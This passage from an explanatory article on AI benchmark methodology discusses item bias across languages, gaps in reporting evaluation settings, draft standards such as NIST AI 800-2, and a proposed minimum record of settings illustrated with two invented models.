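The shifts were large, changing the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points on average. The percentages of items with DIF leave out the most stable quarter of the items. If none of those has DIF, the shares of all items are about 36% and 24%. Some items were also probably flagged wrongly, because the significance tests treat the models as independent. Translation changes the items themselves, so a language is not a deployment setting, and a new system prompt may cause much less DIF.

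The rankings stayed largely the same despite this much DIF. Dhar and colleagues used the simplest IRT model to select half the items in one language, and those items ranked the AI models much as the full test did in another language. The median rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. Shifts in individual items can cancel out in the total, and many of them affect all models alike. A DIF test is therefore good for finding faulty items, but it is a poor substitute for checking directly whether two models change order.

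Most invariance research on language models concerns personality and attitudes. Sühr and colleagues found that the factor loadings of a human personality test didn't match those estimated from a language model's answers, so the same answer can mean different things for a person and a model. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers were acceptably consistent when the researchers reworded the items slightly, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. They left out factor analysis because nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be.

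Contreras wrote a new questionnaire about how language models behave, such as how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers. The same five factors appeared in both halves of the data, but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with human ratings of their behaviour (0.09 on average). Some items asked about a tendency directly, and others described a situation and offered four responses. For the same tendencies, the two forms ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). Contreras ran every item with the same minimal system prompt and temperature, so the study doesn't show how changing either would affect the results.

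These failures are only weak evidence against capability benchmarks. A model answering a questionnaire describes what it would do, and the description can be wrong, whereas a model taking a mathematics test has to solve the problem, which is much closer to the ability we want to measure.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) offers a more reassuring result from a different task. It applies the simplest IRT model to language models that judge whether comments are hateful. Each language model's severity stayed largely the same when the researchers asked it the rating questions one at a time.

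The missing study would be feasible for small open models. Running 100 of them on 1,000 short questions under two settings takes 200,000 answers, fewer than the 568,900 that Dhar and colleagues collected. The results might not carry over to the leading models, which are too few to analyze separately. For those models, an evaluator can run each item several times under both settings, find the items whose success rates change most, and test the likely causes one at a time.

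## Reporting the settings so that others can compare

After controlling the settings and testing alternatives, an evaluator still has to publish enough detail for others to check the result. Most published scores come with far too little detail to allow that.

### What public results leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, counted the gaps in reporting. They built a system that gathers benchmark results from leaderboards, evaluation libraries and volunteers, and matches different names for the same model or benchmark. In June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models.

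The system files each result under a model, a benchmark and a metric, which is the scoring rule. It also keeps the parts of a benchmark separate. For example, it identifies a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" as accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, reported by Artificial Analysis. The main findings are:

| Finding | Share | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic field | 96.5% | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
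| Results that only one party has reported | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Results on which organisations clearly disagree | 51.9% | 94 of 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

For an ordinary test, the basic fields are the temperature and the token limit. For an agent, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A result can pass a check for these fields without reporting the system prompt, the effort level or the name of the host, yet only 3.5% do. The token limit is missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result reports an evaluation plan or limits on the run.

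A setting left blank in the database may have been published elsewhere. Some results come from leaderboards that may show only a score, with the settings in a separate paper. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' had 0.0%. A figure of exactly zero may partly reflect how the system collects developers' results. Some blanks are correct, because models such as GPT-6 Astra don't support a custom temperature. The 96.5% is best read as the share of results that nobody could repeat from the database alone.

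The figure for disagreement needs more careful interpretation. The system flags a group when its scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 run from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, a gap much too large to be due to chance on 500 questions. The gap for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro is larger, with Hugging Face reporting 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%, but it is weaker evidence of disagreement. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

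The 5% threshold also doesn't adjust for the number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the answer to each has a 15% chance of changing between right and wrong from one run to the next. Two runs of the same model under the same settings would then differ by more than 5 points about one time in six.

About 900 pairs of model and benchmark have reports from several parties, and only 7.2% of those pairs show a gap above the threshold on any metric. The 51.9% therefore does not mean that half of all repeated results disagree. The two percentages have different denominators, although Reuel and colleagues present them as equivalent. Presumably most of the 900 pairs have no two scores on the same metric, so their scores can't be compared.

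A score can be accurate even when its settings aren't reported. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs, even though the common libraries all set up that test differently. But when settings are missing, a reader can't tell in advance which scores independent runs will reproduce.

### What the standards ask for

Several bodies have written guidance on what to report, often building on NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it as a draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. A list of updates from NIST showed no final version in early December, so evaluators who follow AI 800-2 should cite it as a draft. By then the agency had turned to another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating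 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

AI 800-2 contains nine practices, from defining the objective to qualifying the final claim. Much of its advice on settings concerns agents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a group that wants independent checks on how agents behave, praises the document's coverage of harnesses, stopping conditions and budgets for tokens, time and money.

NIST also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which the evaluator changes a setting and runs the test again. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University describe over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Agents often coped well with real faults such as a timeout, but failed when someone reworded the request. The researchers therefore want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly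 as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

The international network of AI institutes completed its own guide in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide follows NIST on test design and gives more advice on elicitation. An evaluator who tunes a prompt should record what changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

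*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives broader advice. It recommends that evaluators report the model version, the temperature, the system and user prompts, and any other setting that could affect the result. It also recommends disclosing conflicts of interest and giving confidence intervals. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. That caution is sensible, but if both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison can show a reliable difference even when the intervals overlap.

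Every Eval Ever, a more technical approach, is a common data format and public repository for test results. It supplies the run data for Reuel and colleagues' system. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that developers publish about their models. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

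| | Settings covered | Comparability or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | prompts, attempts per item, harness, budgets, stopping conditions | comparability is a design principle; discusses sensitivity analyses |
| International network | prompt format, inference settings, each change made during tuning | same scoring for every model; matched prompts and settings where the aim calls for them |
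| Canada | version, temperature, prompts, anything else that affects results | disclosure, with confidence intervals |
| Every Eval Ever | temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt template, reasoning, agent plan and limits | disclosure |
| STREAM | enough detail for outsiders to judge a test's rigour | disclosure |
| EU code of practice | whatever others need to reproduce the result | evidence that each evaluation is valid, which is not the same as evidence that two are comparable |

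NIST comes closest to asking for evidence that a comparison still holds when the settings change. The burden of proof is clearer in human testing, where anyone who calls two versions of a test interchangeable has to supply the evidence.

### Why disclosure alone doesn't make scores comparable

Suppose one laboratory reports 71% for model A at high effort, and another reports 67% for model B at medium effort. Both publish every setting. A reader can see that the comparison is unfair but can't correct it. The correction depends on how B responds to more effort, and only a run of B at high effort can show that.

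Matching the settings would make this comparison fair, but it wouldn't remove the interaction between model and setting. The reversals that Li and colleagues counted suggest that two evaluators could each match their settings, disclose all of them, and still reach opposite conclusions about which model is better. Readers could see from the disclosures where the two tests differed, but they would need results under more than one setting to learn how widely either conclusion holds.

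A complete form can also create false confidence. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as a sign of a good evaluation, when it measures only the documentation. A developer could thoroughly describe a badly chosen prompt and still score well.

### A minimum record

The record below draws on the guidance above and on the effects that researchers have measured. It is not a published standard, and it is meant to be short enough to use.

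| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Aim | common, best or deployed conditions, and the decision that the result should inform |
| Model and date | dated version, the name that the service returned, first and last day of testing |
| Access path | API, outside host or chat product; memory and web search on or off |
| Prompts | the full system prompt, templates and tool descriptions |
| Length and effort | values requested, reasoning tokens used, cost per task |
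| Sampling and token limits | temperature, top-p, limit, share of replies cut off |
| Harness and resources | version, tools, stopping rules, time limit, memory, network access |
| Runs | number of runs, results for each item, interval for the difference |
| Errors | failed requests, retries, effect on the score |
| Unreadable answers | share for each model, effect on the score |
| Alternative setting | the same comparison with at least one important setting changed |

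Several items include both what the evaluator requested and what happened, such as the effort level and the number of reasoning tokens used, because a service can accept a setting and ignore it.

The results for each task matter as much as the average. The Princeton researchers point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

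Evaluators can't see every setting, because chat products don't reveal their temperature and even an API may add hidden instructions. Leaving a setting blank is ambiguous, so a report can state whether the evaluator set the value, the documentation gives it as a default, the model doesn't support the setting, or nobody outside the company knows the value. For unknown settings, the evaluator can add indirect evidence, such as the number of prompt tokens that the service charged for.

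**Confidential prompts.** A company may refuse to publish a system prompt that it spent months writing. ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold dangerous content, methods of attack and test questions that could leak into training, but it does not list commercial secrets. ISED also suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies and to developers, which could work here too. The company could give the full prompt to an independent evaluator and tell the public how long it is and whether it restricts length, reasoning or format. It could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that the evaluator could check later that nobody had edited the prompt. Best of all, it could rerun the comparison with a prompt it is willing to publish. If the lead hardly changes, readers have less need to see the confidential prompt.

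Reuel and colleagues note that people have not widely adopted documentation they have to complete by hand. Their own data support this, since the field for a link to an advance plan of the study is empty for every benchmark in their system. Software can fill in most of the information instead. Every Eval Ever has converters that take data from common packages such as HELM and Inspect, and an evaluator's script could log almost everything in the minimum record. A person would still have to write the aim, choose the alternative setting and explain anything withheld.

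Leaderboards could also require the record for new results and label old ones as undocumented. This would be more practical than refusing all incomplete results, since requiring even the two basic fields would exclude nearly everything already published.

### The record for two invented models

Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B as agents that answer questions about company spreadsheets, then reports that "A is better than B." The test has 500 tasks, each with a numerical answer.

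| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | common conditions, to choose a model for a spreadsheet assistant | same |
| Model and date | version of October 1, 2026; tested November 9–13 | "B-latest", no dated version on offer; same days |
| Access path | developer's API, no web search | developer's API, no web search |
| Prompts | published in full | same text |
| Length and effort | no length instruction; high effort; 24,000 reasoning tokens and 30 cents per task | no length instruction; high effort; 10,000 reasoning tokens and 14 cents per task |
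| Sampling and token limits | temperature and top-p unsupported; 64,000 tokens; 0.2% cut off | defaults, 1.0 for both; 64,000 tokens; 0.2% cut off |
| Harness and resources | one open-source harness, Python tool, one hour, 16 GB of memory, no network | same |
| Runs | 3 per task | 3 per task |
| Errors | 4 failed requests, all successful on retry | 11 failed requests, all successful on retry |
| Unreadable answers | 0.8%, marked wrong | 4.4%, marked wrong |
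| **Score at high effort** | **71.0%** | **66.0%** |
| Alternative: medium effort | 64.0% | 67.0% |

A leads by 5.0 points at high effort, with a paired 95% interval from 1.7 to 8.3. At medium effort A trails by 3.0 points, with an interval from −6.3 to 0.3.

For the last row, rerunning the whole main test at medium effort could cost nearly as much as the original run, which took 1,500 attempts per model and cost $660. A smaller check, with one attempt by each model at 200 of the tasks, would cost at most $88, assuming that medium effort costs no more than high. If the models disagree on 22% of the tasks, the interval around the difference would be about 6.5 points either way. With A behind by 3 points, it would run from −9.5 to 3.5, which would cast serious doubt on a 5-point lead for A at medium effort. An evaluator who can't afford the smaller check should limit the claim to the one setting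 tested.

As in a larger study, the evaluator should choose the alternative setting before seeing any scores. Medium effort is a good choice here because many customers will use it to save money.

### Accepting, limiting or rejecting the claim

The two columns show that both models ran with the same prompt, harness and machine, and the few failed requests didn't distort the comparison. The sampling settings differ, but B ran at its developer's defaults and A's can't be changed. The effort levels have the same name, but A used more than twice as many reasoning tokens as B, so the record can't support a claim that A does better with the same amount of work.

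The reader can then estimate how much of A's lead a fault could explain. Cut-off replies are too rare to matter, but unreadable answers could matter because B had many more of them. If those answers were right as often as the readable ones, A would score 71.6% and B 69.0%. That would halve A's lead, and the rest could be chance. The assumption may be too generous to B, and the evaluator can check it by reading the 78 replies that the program failed to read.

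Whether to believe that "A is better than B" then depends on what the reader needs to know:

- **Accept.** A company plans to use this harness at high effort, and its software can't read badly formatted answers either. For this company, B's format failures are real failures. It can expect about five more usable answers per hundred tasks from A, at an extra cost of $16, or $3.20 for each additional one.
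- **Limit.** A researcher wants to know which model is better at analysing spreadsheets. The record supports only the narrower statement that A had more answers accepted at high effort. The researcher should wait for the evaluator to rescore the unreadable replies, and even then shouldn't extend the result to medium effort.
- **Reject.** Another company will run the assistant at medium effort. Nothing in the record suggests that A is better there, and B may well be. Someone choosing between the two companies' chat products should also reject the claim, because the evaluator tested neither product.

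Without the last row of the record, the company that plans to use medium effort might have bought A because of a lead that doesn't exist at that level.

When a record omits a setting, a reader should similarly judge how far that setting could plausibly move the score, and compare that with the size of the lead. Suppose the evaluator had forgotten to set A's effort level and the service had used medium by default. A would have scored 64% and B 66%, and the headline would have named B as the winner. But changing the effort level moves A's score by 7 points, so a 2-point lead with an unknown effort level is very weak evidence that B is better. A 30-point lead could still hold if several settings with effects of this size were missing. Anthropic's advice to distrust leads below 3 points when the machine set-up is undocumented applies the same reasoning to one setting.

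Even the company that accepts the claim can't rely on it indefinitely. The Box Commons criticises NIST's draft for treating an evaluation as a single event, with no advice on when to repeat it. The name "B-latest" may refer to a different model next month, and a new version of the harness could change both scores. The company should keep a few dozen of the tasks and rerun them after any announced update, and at regular intervals in case of unannounced ones. A set this small will catch only large changes, but it can show when the full comparison needs repeating.
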